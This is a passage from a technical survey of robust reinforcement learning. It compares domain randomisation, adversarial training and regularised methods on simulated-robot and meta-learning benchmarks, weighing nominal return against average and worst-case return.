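Sampling error should have the same effect. Suppose an agent knows that one route is worth 10 points and has tried 20 others only a few times. Each of the others is actually worth 9, but its estimate has a standard error of 2. An agent that takes the route with the highest estimate almost always picks one of the others and earns 9. An agent that first deducts two standard errors (4 points) from each uncertain estimate keeps the known route about 88% of the time and earns 9.88 on average. With 100 times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.2 and both agents earn 10.

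The penalty must shrink as the error does. If one of the other routes has a true value of 12, an agent that has the larger dataset but still deducts 4 points will value that route at about 8 and reject it, losing 2 points of average return. If the agent deducts two standard errors instead, the penalty is only 0.4 and it chooses the better route. An uncertainty set of fixed size can therefore raise average return when data are scarce and lower it when they are plentiful.

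Two experiments from earlier sections fit this account but test it only indirectly. In Aryal and colleagues' two-armed problem (2026), preparing for the worst case helped only when the agent's beliefs were badly wrong. The humanoid robot (2025) followed commands best after training with a moderate range of randomisation, as expected if some regularisation helps but too much hurts. A direct test would compare robust and ordinary training on progressively larger datasets, which neither experiment did.

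More data does not fix every training failure. In Greenberg and colleagues' bound, an agent's chance of escaping blindness to success falls as the batch grows, because a larger batch is less likely to contain unusually few of the lowest-return episodes. Such an agent needs a different training schedule or different sampling rather than more episodes from the same procedure.

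## What do control benchmarks show when the physics changes?

In most robust control experiments, researchers train a policy on a simulated robot, usually in MuJoCo, then change the mass of a leg, the friction of the floor or the strength of the motors and measure the return again. Because these experiments compare trained policies, their results reflect pessimistic objectives and incomplete training as well as real conflicts between environments. The results also depend on the test range, so the same two policies can show a trade-off between average and worst-case return over one range of masses and an improvement in both over another.

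### How the main methods train

Each robust method builds on an ordinary learning algorithm. Common choices are TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuse stored experience, and PPO, which learns only from recent episodes. Without a robust addition, these algorithms normally train only in the reference environment.

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the sampled environments. EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization, 2016) also samples many simulated models, but gives more weight to those on which the policy does poorly (Liu, Kuang and Wang, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, 2024). If the policy learned only from the worst 10 of 100 equally likely models, each of those ten would count for 10% of the update instead of 1%.

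Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL, 2017) trains an agent against an adversary that applies forces to the robot, for example to the foot of a one-legged hopper. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, and the two take turns training. The adversary can change the forces at every step in response to the robot's movements, whereas the robot's mass stays fixed throughout an episode. Robustness to these forces therefore need not carry over to a change in mass.

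The adversary's strength needs tuning for each task. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limited the force to 5 newtons on three walking and running robots. For a maze task it allowed 10 newtons, but gave the agent two rounds of updates for each round the adversary received and set a 25% probability of no force.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways training against one adversary can go wrong. The adversary may get stuck on a weak attack, so the agent never meets the worst case. Or it may have so much freedom that the agent sacrifices performance in realistic conditions to prepare for impossible ones. The paper's method trains several adversaries and maximises the agent's mean return against the worst k of them. The paper reports more robust policies than its baselines on several MuJoCo tasks. The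 averaging makes the objective less pessimistic only while the adversaries differ, because if they all found the worst attack, the mean over the worst k would again be the worst case.

M2TD3 (2022) lets the adversary choose the physical parameters. Its critic, the network that estimates future return, takes these parameters as an input along with the state and action, so a single critic can be used to compare many environments. The adversary changes the parameters to lower the critic's estimate, and the policy changes its actions to raise it. Errors in the estimates for rarely visited parameters can push both of these changes in the wrong direction.

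*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) replaces this game with a series of ordinary training problems. Its method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), starts from a default policy trained by domain randomisation. It searches for the environment in which that policy does worst, trains a new SAC policy for that environment alone and adds it to a pool. It then repeats these steps with the combined policy until the search finds no environment in which that policy does worse than the pool's estimate.

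In each state, the combined policy follows the pool member whose estimate of future return is lowest. Each member also has a model that predicts the next state. IWOCS ignores a member if its model mispredicted the latest transition, and it falls back on the default policy if no member passes this test. The test depends on how the robot has just moved, so the combined policy can adapt to the physics to some extent.

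The approach relies on the best guaranteed return being equal to the optimal return in the hardest environment, which is true for (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets but can fail for others. In Grand-Clément's coin-tossing problem, for example, a policy that knows the right action earns twice what the best policy without memory can guarantee. As Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge, the sets in their MuJoCo tests are not rectangular, so IWOCS is not guaranteed to find the best worst-case return there.

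### Different baselines, different verdicts

Zouitine and colleagues compared IWOCS with earlier methods on 11 test problems, using six simulated robots and varying two or three physical parameters at a time. They took the other methods' scores from the 2022 paper that introduced M2TD3. The worst case is the lowest return over an evenly spaced grid of parameter values, and the average is the mean return over the same grid.

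TD3, trained only in the reference environment, has a normalised score of 0. M2TD3 scores 1 where it did better than TD3 and −1 where it did worse. The scale differs for each row and measure, so a gain of 1 in worst-case performance does not cancel a loss of 1 in average performance.

| Robot, parameters varied | Domain randomisation: worst | Average | M2TD3: worst | Average | IWOCS: worst | Average |
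|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 0.02 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.27 | 1.03 |
| Ant, 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.43 | −1.06 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 0.84 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.11 |
| Hopper, 2 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.34 | 2.26 |
| Walker, 2 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Walker, 3 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.10 | 1.95 |

Domain randomisation had higher average and worst-case performance than TD3 on all 11 problems, although its worst-case gain on the two-parameter Ant problem was negligible. M2TD3 outperformed TD3 by both measures on eight problems. On the other three, it had better worst-case performance but a lower average.

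M2TD3 had a better worst case but a lower average than domain randomisation on six problems. It did better on both measures on three problems and worse on both on two. Domain randomisation therefore often achieved a higher average, although a comparison with TD3 alone would suggest that M2TD3's worst-case objective usually does not reduce average performance.

IWOCS beat domain randomisation on both average and worst-case performance on six problems, including all the Hopper and Walker problems. On three others, its average was higher but its worst case was lower, the opposite of the usual trade-off. On both Ant problems, it did worse on both measures. RARL did worse than TD3 on both measures for Ant and Walker, but it used DDPG, TD3's predecessor, which may explain part of the gap.

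IWOCS's largest worst-case gain, on the two-parameter Hopper, came from its default policy, before any search for worst cases. In all ten runs, that policy already had a worst-case return of about 3,350. One round of search and training changed neither the worst environment nor its return, so the procedure stopped. The default policy was trained using domain randomisation with SAC, while the domain-randomisation results in the table used TD3. Even SAC trained only in the reference environment had a worst-case return of about 1,400 on this problem, compared with about 530 for M2TD3. The ordinary learning algorithm therefore mattered more here than the robust objective.

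Hopper also accounts for most of IWOCS's overall lead. IWOCS's normalised worst-case score averages 1.88 over the 11 problems but 1.08 without the two Hopper problems, about the same as M2TD3's. The search also helped on the two-parameter HalfCheetah, where trying every point on a grid of environments nearly doubled the worst-case return, from 1.57 to about 3.0. The random search used for the table scales better to many parameters but reached only 1.81.

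The normalised averages can exaggerate gains too. On a humanoid stand-up task with three varied parameters, IWOCS has a normalised average of 7.75. Its unnormalised average is 1.63, compared with 1.09 for M2TD3 and, by implication, about 1.01 for TD3, so its gain over TD3 is about 60%. The normalised figure is so high because M2TD3 and TD3 barely differ on this task.

Zouitine and colleagues gave IWOCS the same training budget as the other methods, 4 million steps for two parameters and 5 million for three, divided between the default policy and the members of the pool. This budget excludes the episodes used to find the worst environments. The random search tries 600 environments for each of ten settings of the prediction test, or about 6,000 episodes per round. IWOCS runs on Hopper and Walker took roughly twice as long as SAC runs with the same number of training steps.

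IWOCS may have struggled on Ant because the parameter ranges were so wide. When a mass is close to zero, the robot moves chaotically, and the stored experience can mislead the learner. A policy trained specifically for the worst environment may then do badly even in that environment, so adding it to the pool of policies gives little protection.

### How the test range changes the result

Suppose an ordinary policy returns 100 in the reference environment and loses 10 points for every 10% change in a robot's mass. A robust policy returns 80 and loses 2 points for the same change. The table shows their average and worst-case returns when every change up to a limit is equally likely.

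| Largest change in mass | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst | Robust: average | Robust: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| 40% | 80 | 60 | 76 | 72 |
| 80% | 60 | 20 | 72 | 64 |

With a limit of 20%, the ordinary policy is better on both measures. With a limit of 40%, each policy is better on one measure, and with a limit of 80%, the robust policy is better on both. The policies are the same in every row, and the robust one loses 20 points of nominal return in each. For these two policies, the trade-off appears only when the limit is between 25% and 50%.

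The IWOCS comparison used very wide ranges. The ant's front left leg has a reference mass of 0.04, and the tests varied it from 0.01 to 3.0, which is 75 times the reference. If ten values are spaced evenly over that range, nine are more than seven times the reference mass. The average therefore mostly measures how well the policies control ants with extremely heavy legs. TD3 never trained on such ants, so a higher average than TD3's does not show that a robust method kept its performance on the ordinary ant.

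Average performance depends on how heavily each condition is weighted, as well as on the range of conditions tested. In the example with changes of up to 80%, suppose that four robots in five match the reference exactly and the fifth has a random change in mass. The ordinary policy then averages 92 and the robust one 78.4, while their worst cases remain 20 and 64. The robust policy now has a better worst case but a lower average, whereas it appeared better on both measures with the even grid because that grid gave too much weight to rare conditions.

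A grid can also make the worst case look better than it is, because returns may drop sharply between grid points, for instance where a heavier body makes a walking robot lose its balance. Adding points to a grid can lower the measured worst case but never raise it, so worst cases from grids of different density are not directly comparable.

### Increasing the disturbance during training

Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the adversary during training and kept the rest of the method the same. Their experiment used a form of action-robust training in which the adversary changes every action slightly, instead of occasionally taking control. If the agent chooses a and the adversary b, the robot carries out

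(1 − α)a + αb.

If the agent sends a motor its maximum command of 1 and the adversary sends −1, the robot receives 0.6 at α = 0.2 and 0.98 at α = 0.01. Training against the stronger adversary, at α = 0.2, therefore prepares the agent for a robot whose motors sometimes lose 40% of their power.

On three MuJoCo tasks, training with a weak adversary (α = 0.01) gave about the same return in the training environment as ordinary training. With a stronger adversary (α = 0.2), this return fell considerably on some tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. But the stronger adversary gave better results on most tasks when the test environment had a different mass or other changed parameters. Liu and colleagues then tried a range of strengths up to 0.2. The return in the training environment generally fell as α rose, but not steadily, so a slightly stronger adversary sometimes gave a better policy than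 a weaker one.

They call this a trade-off between average performance and robustness, but by "average performance" they mean the return in the training environment, which is nominal performance. The experiment does not show whether average return over different masses also fell.

Their measure of robustness is also a ratio of each policy's return in the changed environment to its own return at the original mass, so a worse policy can score higher. A policy that returns 100 at the original mass and 70 with a heavier body keeps 70% of its return. One that returns 60 and 54 keeps 90%, although it does worse in both environments.

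Liu and colleagues avoid choosing one fixed strength by adjusting α during training according to the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. They report that this method did better than SAC, their baseline, when the environment's parameters changed.

### A larger comparison in 2026

Newer benchmarks test more kinds of change under a common procedure. RRLS (2024) focuses on continuous control, while Robust-Gymnasium (2025) covers a wider range of control and robotics tasks. Chen and colleagues compared which of four parts of the decision problem each benchmark varies: observations, actions, transitions, and rewards or costs. RRLS varies two and Robust-Gymnasium all four, including several at once. But by their count, each benchmark evaluated only four robust algorithms.

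Chen and colleagues built RobustRLlib to compare more algorithms. In their main experiment, they test 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 perturbation settings in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Half the settings are for online algorithms, which learn by interacting with a simulator, and half are for offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset. Most settings change gravity, friction, or the robot's body or motors, and a few let an adversary alter the robot's actions.

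Each algorithm was trained with five random seeds, then run for 20 episodes in each setting with learning turned off. Returns are rescaled so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference scores for each task. On Hopper, 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's, and 10 points on the scale equal about 325 points of return.

The settings fall into four levels, from the mildest shifts to the strongest. On the locomotion tasks, these are changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction. The robust algorithms had a higher mean score than the others at every level. From the mildest level to the strongest, both groups' scores fell and the robust algorithms' advantage narrowed from 10.3 points to 5.1.

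The robust algorithms' advantage was largest near the reference environment. If they had given up performance in ordinary conditions for protection in extreme ones, it should have been smallest there, as in the mass example. One possible reason is that some of them trained only for small changes. On the locomotion tasks, the SAC version of domain randomisation varied gravity, the body and the motors by at most 10%, so every level above the mildest lay outside its training range. The robust algorithms may also have started from better base algorithms or had more training.

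To isolate the effect of the base algorithm, Chen and colleagues compared robust methods with the algorithms they modify. The table shows the gains over those algorithms beside each group's lead over the mean of all six standard algorithms, averaged over the shifted settings.

| Group of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | 95% interval | Methods with a matched base | Group's lead over all standard algorithms |
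|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated future states | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 | 9.8 |

The methods that generate future states had the largest lead over the standard algorithms, 9.8 points, but most of it came from a strong base algorithm. They gained only 2.5 points over that base, with an interval that includes zero. The ten methods with a matched base gained about 4 points over it on average, roughly half the lead of all 14 robust methods over the standard group. The groups also differ in how many of their algorithms learn online, with six of the 14 robust algorithms doing so but only two of the six standard ones.

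Even the matched comparisons differ in training. PPO trained for 2 million steps, while ATLA and its variant ATLA-SA, which train PPO against corrupted observations, trained for about 5 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets to match the original ATLA experiments. ATLA-SA also has a memory of 100 steps on most tasks, which could help it identify the changed physics. Some offline methods had two or three times as many updates as the standard algorithms on several tasks. The online methods that change the training environment, including domain randomisation and RARL, had the same budgets as their base algorithms, so their 6.6-point gain is the clearest evidence that robust training itself raised average return.

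### What the pooled scores leave out

These scores are averages over 220 perturbation settings, not worst cases. The settings exclude the unchanged environment, which Chen and colleagues tested separately, so the leads of 10.3 and 5.1 points do not measure the change in nominal return. Finding a trade-off between average and worst-case performance would require each algorithm's lowest score across the settings as well as its mean.

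The size of the physical change at each level varies by task. In one maze task, motors 20% weaker than normal belong to the mildest level, and motors 20% stronger belong to the next. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the mildest motor setting is a 60% reduction. Averaging over tasks therefore combines small and large physical changes at the same level, which makes the narrowing advantage harder to interpret.

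The main experiment also changes only one factor at a time. Outside it, 44 of the benchmark's 273 settings test individual kinds of shift in more detail, and the remaining nine include combinations of shifts. In one combination, Hopper faces altered friction, mass and motor strength, sudden pushes, noisy motor commands and delays. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline algorithms on combinations for Hopper and for an arm that pushes objects. Each combination lowered scores more than any of its component shifts did alone, and both algorithms fell below half their nominal scores. A worst-case search that changed one factor at a time would miss these conditions.

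Across the 44 detailed settings, the best online method also depended on the kind of change. Domain randomisation with SAC did best when the physics changed or actions arrived late, while ATLA-SA did best when observations or actions were disturbed, although it was designed only for disturbed observations. The choice of shifts to include in the average could therefore affect which method appears most robust.

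The score can also omit the most important failure. In a separate simulated task, a robot arm had to open a drawer under physical changes outside the training range. SPiDR, a method that adds a safety constraint, and domain randomisation with PPO both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. But SPiDR stayed within the joint strain limit in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation never did. If the return counts only whether the drawer opens, the two methods have the same average return.

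## What do control benchmarks show when observations are corrupted?

Slight sensor errors can make a robot fail even when its physics match the simulator exactly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this problem as a state-adversarial MDP. At each step, an adversary replaces the policy's reading of the true state s with a false one from an allowed set B(s). The policy chooses its action from the false reading, but the environment moves on from the true state. In the control benchmarks, B(s) contains every reading in which each coordinate is within ε of its true value. In normalised units, ε is 0.05 for the Walker robot, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

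Most experiments compare nominal return (the return with correct readings) with worst-case return (the return under the most damaging adversary). Some also report the return under random noise of the same size as the adversary's perturbations, which is an average over perturbations.

For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem where the adversary's actions are false readings and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policy may have to randomise, and that sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every state.

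Memory can help because the agent no longer sees the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a small grid. A policy that always reached its target with correct readings repeatedly hit a trap when an adversary could shift its observed position by one cell. The policy was a lookup table, so neural network errors did not cause the failure. A policy with eight memory states earned close to the full reward against the same adversary, although a new adversary trained against that policy might do more damage.

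### Why a smooth response can cost nominal return

Suppose a robot spends half its time on firm ground and half near an edge, and its sensor readings in the two places differ by less than ε. Walking slowly earns a reward of 6 in either place. Walking fast earns 10 on firm ground but loses 20 near the edge.

| Policy | Return with correct readings | Return in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fast on firm ground, slow near the edge | 8 | −7 |
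| Slow in both places | 6 | 6 |
| Fast in both places | −5 | −5 |

The adversary can make each place look like the other, so a policy that responds differently to the two readings walks fast at the edge. Walking slowly in both places lowers nominal return by 2 points and raises worst-case return by 13. If walking slowly were also best on firm ground, responding the same way to both readings would not lower nominal return.

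A policy that responds smoothly can still perform badly. If it walks fast in both places, its nominal and worst-case returns are equal, but both are poor.

### What each method adds to training

Regularised methods minimise the ordinary training loss plus a robustness loss multiplied by κ, a weight the designer chooses. SA-regularisation, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, penalises the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any allowed reading can cause. With PPO, the penalty is the squared shift in the mean action, scaled by the variance of the actions. The method can limit the largest shift by computing the range of outputs each layer of the network could produce. In the example above, the penalty is zero both for a policy that walks slowly in both places and for one that walks fast in both, so only the ordinary loss distinguishes them.

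Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) explain in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that Radial (2021) applies the ordinary loss to the worst allowed readings. It uses the lowest probability that any allowed reading could produce for an action that is better than average, and the highest for an action that is worse than average. Because Radial finds these limits separately for each action, they may not all occur under the same reading. A rectangular uncertainty set is pessimistic in a similar way.

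WocaR, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced, trains an extra critic to estimate worst-case return:

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ].

Here A(s′) contains every action that an allowed reading of the next state s′ could trigger. WocaR does not need to train an adversary or collect extra episodes. In practice it computes a set somewhat larger than A(s′), so its estimate tends to be too low. The policy's loss combines three terms: the ordinary loss, a term with weight κ_wst that favours actions with a high Q_wc, and a smoothness penalty that is larger in states where the choice of action matters more. In the example, the extra critic would give walking slowly a higher value than walking fast.

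ATLA (Zhang et al., 2021) alternates between training an adversary and training an agent. The adversary learns to corrupt observations in ways that lower the agent's return, and the agent learns to maximise its return under that corruption. The full version adds SA-regularisation and an LSTM, a network with memory. The agent may adapt to the particular type of attacker it meets in training, a weakness that *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out. That paper's method, PA-ATLA, keeps the alternation but trains a different attacker, PA-AD.

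### What happened to nominal return

Liang and colleagues compared these methods on four MuJoCo robots. Each cell gives the nominal return, then the lowest return across random noise and four kinds of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA-regularisation | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
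| ATLA | 6,157 / 2,576 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| Radial | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| WocaR | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

SA-regularisation halved nominal return on HalfCheetah but raised both nominal return and return under attack on Hopper. In the 2020 experiments on Humanoid, which Zhang and colleagues describe as hard to train, with a 376-dimensional state, it raised nominal return from 5,271 to 6,624 and return under attack from 884 to 6,074. Ordinary PPO used the same kind of network as the regularised version, so it had stopped well short of the best policy available on Humanoid. This fits the earlier account of robustness as regularisation of learning errors.

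Too much regularisation can lower nominal return without giving the best protection. In the 2021 experiments, the largest regularisation weight cut nominal return on Hopper to 1,436, and no weight matched ATLA's return under attack.

WocaR had the highest worst-case return on all four tasks. Its nominal return was 15% lower than ordinary PPO's on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Walker and 2% lower on Ant, but 14% higher on Hopper. It therefore beat PPO on both measures only on Hopper.

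The result changes if normal operation includes some sensor noise. Under random noise of size ε, WocaR earned higher returns than ordinary PPO on every task: 5,969 against 5,486 on HalfCheetah, 3,633 against 2,101 on Hopper, 4,244 against 3,007 on Walker and 5,558 against 5,261 on Ant. Average return under noise and worst-case return rose together on all four, even though nominal return fell on three. SA-regularisation still did much worse than PPO on HalfCheetah under random noise, scoring 3,619. These figures come from one agent per method and task, chosen from 30 for its middling performance, and PPO's returns under noise varied widely between episodes.

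The worst-case figures depend on how strong the attacks are. ATLA's Ant agent earned a return of 3,765 against the type of attacker it had trained with, but the PA-AD attack reduced this to 220. An attack that fails to find the worst readings makes a policy look more robust than it is, so each figure is an upper limit on the true worst-case return.

### Moving along a frontier and reaching a better one

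Liang and colleagues also trained WocaR on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah with 40 values of the weight κ_wst between 0 and 1, and plotted ten agents with different weights. As the weight grew, worst-case return rose and nominal return fell. With a weight near 0, training resembled ordinary PPO, with high nominal return and very low worst-case return. But they say that WocaR can always find policies that do better than other robust agents on both measures.

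These statements are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Changing WocaR's weight trades nominal return against worst-case return among the policies WocaR can find, while switching from an older method to WocaR can improve both. On HalfCheetah, for example, the WocaR agent in the table used a weight of 0.8 and beat SA-regularisation by 2,400 points of nominal return and 1,757 in the worst case. If a higher weight lowered its nominal return by another 1,000 points, it would still beat SA-regularisation on both measures.

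The table alone does not support such a broad claim of dominance. At the weights used there, WocaR beats all four earlier robust methods on both measures only on Ant. On Walker, it beats only ATLA on both, and Radial's nominal return is 1,095 points higher than WocaR's. To dominate each method, WocaR needs a weight suited to that comparison. Its frontier is only the best that one training method found, so the true Pareto frontier may be better.

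Two additions to ATLA raised both its nominal and attacked returns on HalfCheetah. Without memory, ATLA had a nominal return of 5,417 and an attacked return of 2,170. Adding an LSTM raised these to 5,766 and 2,485, and then adding SA-regularisation raised them to 6,157 and 4,806. PA-AD, a later attack, lowered the last figure to 2,576. Memory did not help without robust training. Ordinary PPO with an LSTM had a lower nominal return than PPO without one, and its attacked return was −886. WocaR also used an LSTM, whereas the SA-regularisation agents did not, so memory may explain part of WocaR's lead over them.

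### How large can the gap be?

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues proposed adjusting the robustness weight during training instead of fixing it in advance. Their method starts from a bound on the gap between nominal return J(π) and worst-case return J_wc(π):

J(π) − J_wc(π) ≤ [ 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)² ] × D.

Here max|R| is the largest absolute reward, and D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities under the correct reading and under the adversary's, averaged over the states the policy visits under correct readings. Changing the actions alters the immediate rewards, which can lower the total discounted reward by up to 2 max|R| D/(1 − γ). It also leads to different states, which can lower the total by up to a further 2γ max|R| D/(1 − γ)². The bound is the sum of these two limits. Zhang and colleagues' earlier bound omitted a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the part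 for immediate rewards, and it used the largest policy change in any state instead of the average.

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so the gap can never exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if D is below 0.01. Guaranteeing that a policy with a nominal return of 50 loses no more than 20% of it, or 10 points, requires D to be at most 0.0005. If the policy draws a single action from a normal distribution, the mean action can then shift by only about a thousandth of the distribution's standard deviation.

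The constant is so large because small changes can cause irreversible failures. Suppose a policy earns 1 at every step until it makes a mistake, after which it loses 1 at every step forever. With correct readings it makes no mistakes and returns 100. If false readings give it a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it returns about −0.5 on average. The gap is about 100, half of what the bound allows. In tasks where the agent can recover, the gap may be far smaller.

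Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds containing the Radial and WocaR objectives, each with the SA-regularisation penalty added. They argue that these bounds explain why the penalty improves both methods. The argument is weak for WocaR because, by a standard identity, the WocaR term in its bound equals minus the gap. Adding the gap to both sides and halving gives back the SA-regularisation bound, so the WocaR version adds no information. The experimental evidence for combining WocaR with the penalty does not depend on this argument.

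### Letting the weight adjust

Andam and colleagues maximise nominal return J(π) while keeping worst-case return J_wc(π) at or above a threshold d. One version, RaC-Mono, requires that worst-case return never fall from one policy update to the next. Two others, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, limit the gap between nominal and worst-case return to a fraction η of the current nominal return. With η = 0.2, the constraint allows the policy to lose at most a fifth of its nominal return under attack.

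Since the true gap is unknown, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use an estimate C(π) based on the bounds. They train the policy to maximise

J(π) − λ(C(π) − Δ),

then update the multiplier λ with a small step size ν:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C(π) − Δ)).

λ rises when the estimated gap exceeds the tolerance, which gives robustness more weight in the next policy update, and falls otherwise. Earlier regularised methods correspond to keeping λ fixed.

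The bound can greatly overestimate the gap, so λ may keep rising when the policy is already robust enough. Andam and colleagues cap λ at a value between 0.05 and 1. If λ stays at its cap, training uses a fixed weight again. They choose the cap and the multiplier's step size by grid search, so the method still needs tuning. They also drop the terms of the bound that measure how far each update moves the policy, and rely on PPO's usual limits on update size instead. This makes training more stable, but the policy may violate the constraint.

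### Did the adaptive weight give a joint gain?

Andam and colleagues tested each method on each task against 2,328 attackers, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier studies. Each cell gives the nominal return, then the lowest return across three families of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-regularisation | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
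| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial with SA-regularisation | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR with SA-regularisation | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

The closest fixed-weight counterpart of RaC-SA is SA-regularisation. For RaC-Radial and RaC-Mono, it is Radial and WocaR respectively, each combined with SA-regularisation. Across the three tasks, the adaptive method did better on both measures in three of the nine comparisons (RaC-SA and RaC-Mono on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Radial on Walker) and worse on both in two (RaC-SA on Hopper and RaC-Mono on Walker). The other four were trade-offs. On Hopper, all three adaptive methods had a lower nominal return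 than their counterparts.

An adaptive method had the highest worst-case return on each task, but an adaptive weight does not reliably improve both average and worst-case performance over a well-chosen fixed weight. The table also doesn't include an ordinary PPO agent, so we can't tell from it whether any of these methods improved on ordinary training by both measures.

Adding SA-regularisation to Radial raised both nominal and worst-case return on HalfCheetah and Walker, whereas adding it to WocaR always raised worst-case return but lowered nominal return. The plain WocaR agents here are much less robust than those of Liang and colleagues, partly because they lack the original method's smoothness penalty. They also have no memory.

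The way Andam and colleagues chose agents favours high scores. From each method's grid search, they kept agents with good nominal returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, ran the full set of attacks on the rest and reported the agent that did best. A designer who trains a single agent should therefore expect lower scores than these. Zhang and colleagues instead reported the agent with median robustness out of 21.

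The reported agents also lost more under attack than their tolerances suggest. On Hopper, RaC-SA had a tolerance of 20%, but its return fell by 53%, from 2,276 to 1,074. The comparison is approximate because the tolerance applies to discounted return during training, while the table gives total return per episode. Capping the multiplier λ can also leave the constraint violated if the cap is too low to enforce it.

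A stricter tolerance did not always give a more robust policy. Under one family of attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial had a return of 4,680 with a tolerance of 20% but only 888 with 10%. The best tolerance for RaC-SA was 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker. Andam and colleagues found that 20% was the most consistent choice overall, but a designer would still have to test several tolerances on each new task.

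## What happens to average performance when meta-learning targets the hardest tasks?

Meta-learning involves the same choice as robust control, with tasks in place of environments. In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) proposed training for the single hardest task. Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed training for the hardest share of tasks. Both papers modify MAML, which learns a starting point for fast adaptation, and both include cases where average performance also rose.

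### From the mean task to the hardest task

Let w be the starting point, and let Fᵢ(w) be the mean loss on task i after one gradient step from w on a few examples. Ordinary MAML solves

min over w of Σ pᵢFᵢ(w),

where pᵢ is the share of training problems that come from task i. A rare task has little influence on this sum, so its loss can stay high.

Task-robust MAML (TR-MAML), the method of Collins and colleagues, solves

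min over w of [ max over i of Fᵢ(w) ] = min over w of [ max over q of Σ qᵢFᵢ(w) ],

where the weights qᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the highest weighted average puts all its weight on the worst task. The solution therefore limits the loss for every possible mix of the training tasks. Collins and colleagues prove a similar limit for new tasks, but only for those that are themselves mixtures of training tasks. A sine wave of medium height is not a mixture of low and high ones, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

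DR-MAML, the method of Wang and colleagues, minimises the mean loss of the worst share b of tasks:

min over w and t of { t + (1/b) E[max(F(w) − t, 0)] }.

This is the earlier threshold formula for the tail of returns, with losses in place of returns and t as the threshold. Ordinary MAML (b = 1) and TR-MAML (b close to 0) are its two extremes.

### What each algorithm discards

TR-MAML starts with equal weights qᵢ. At each step it samples some tasks and measures their losses after adaptation. It then moves w to lower the weighted loss and raises the weight of each sampled task in proportion to that task's loss. To make the weights sum to 1 again, it subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to 0.

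DR-MAML adapts to every task in a batch, estimates the threshold t from the losses, and updates w using only the tasks whose losses are at or above t. It doesn't carry task weights over from one batch to the next.

Suppose a batch contains all five tasks and their losses stay fixed. TR-MAML updates its task weights with a step size of 0.1, and DR-MAML keeps the 60% of tasks with the highest losses. The table shows how much weight each task gets.

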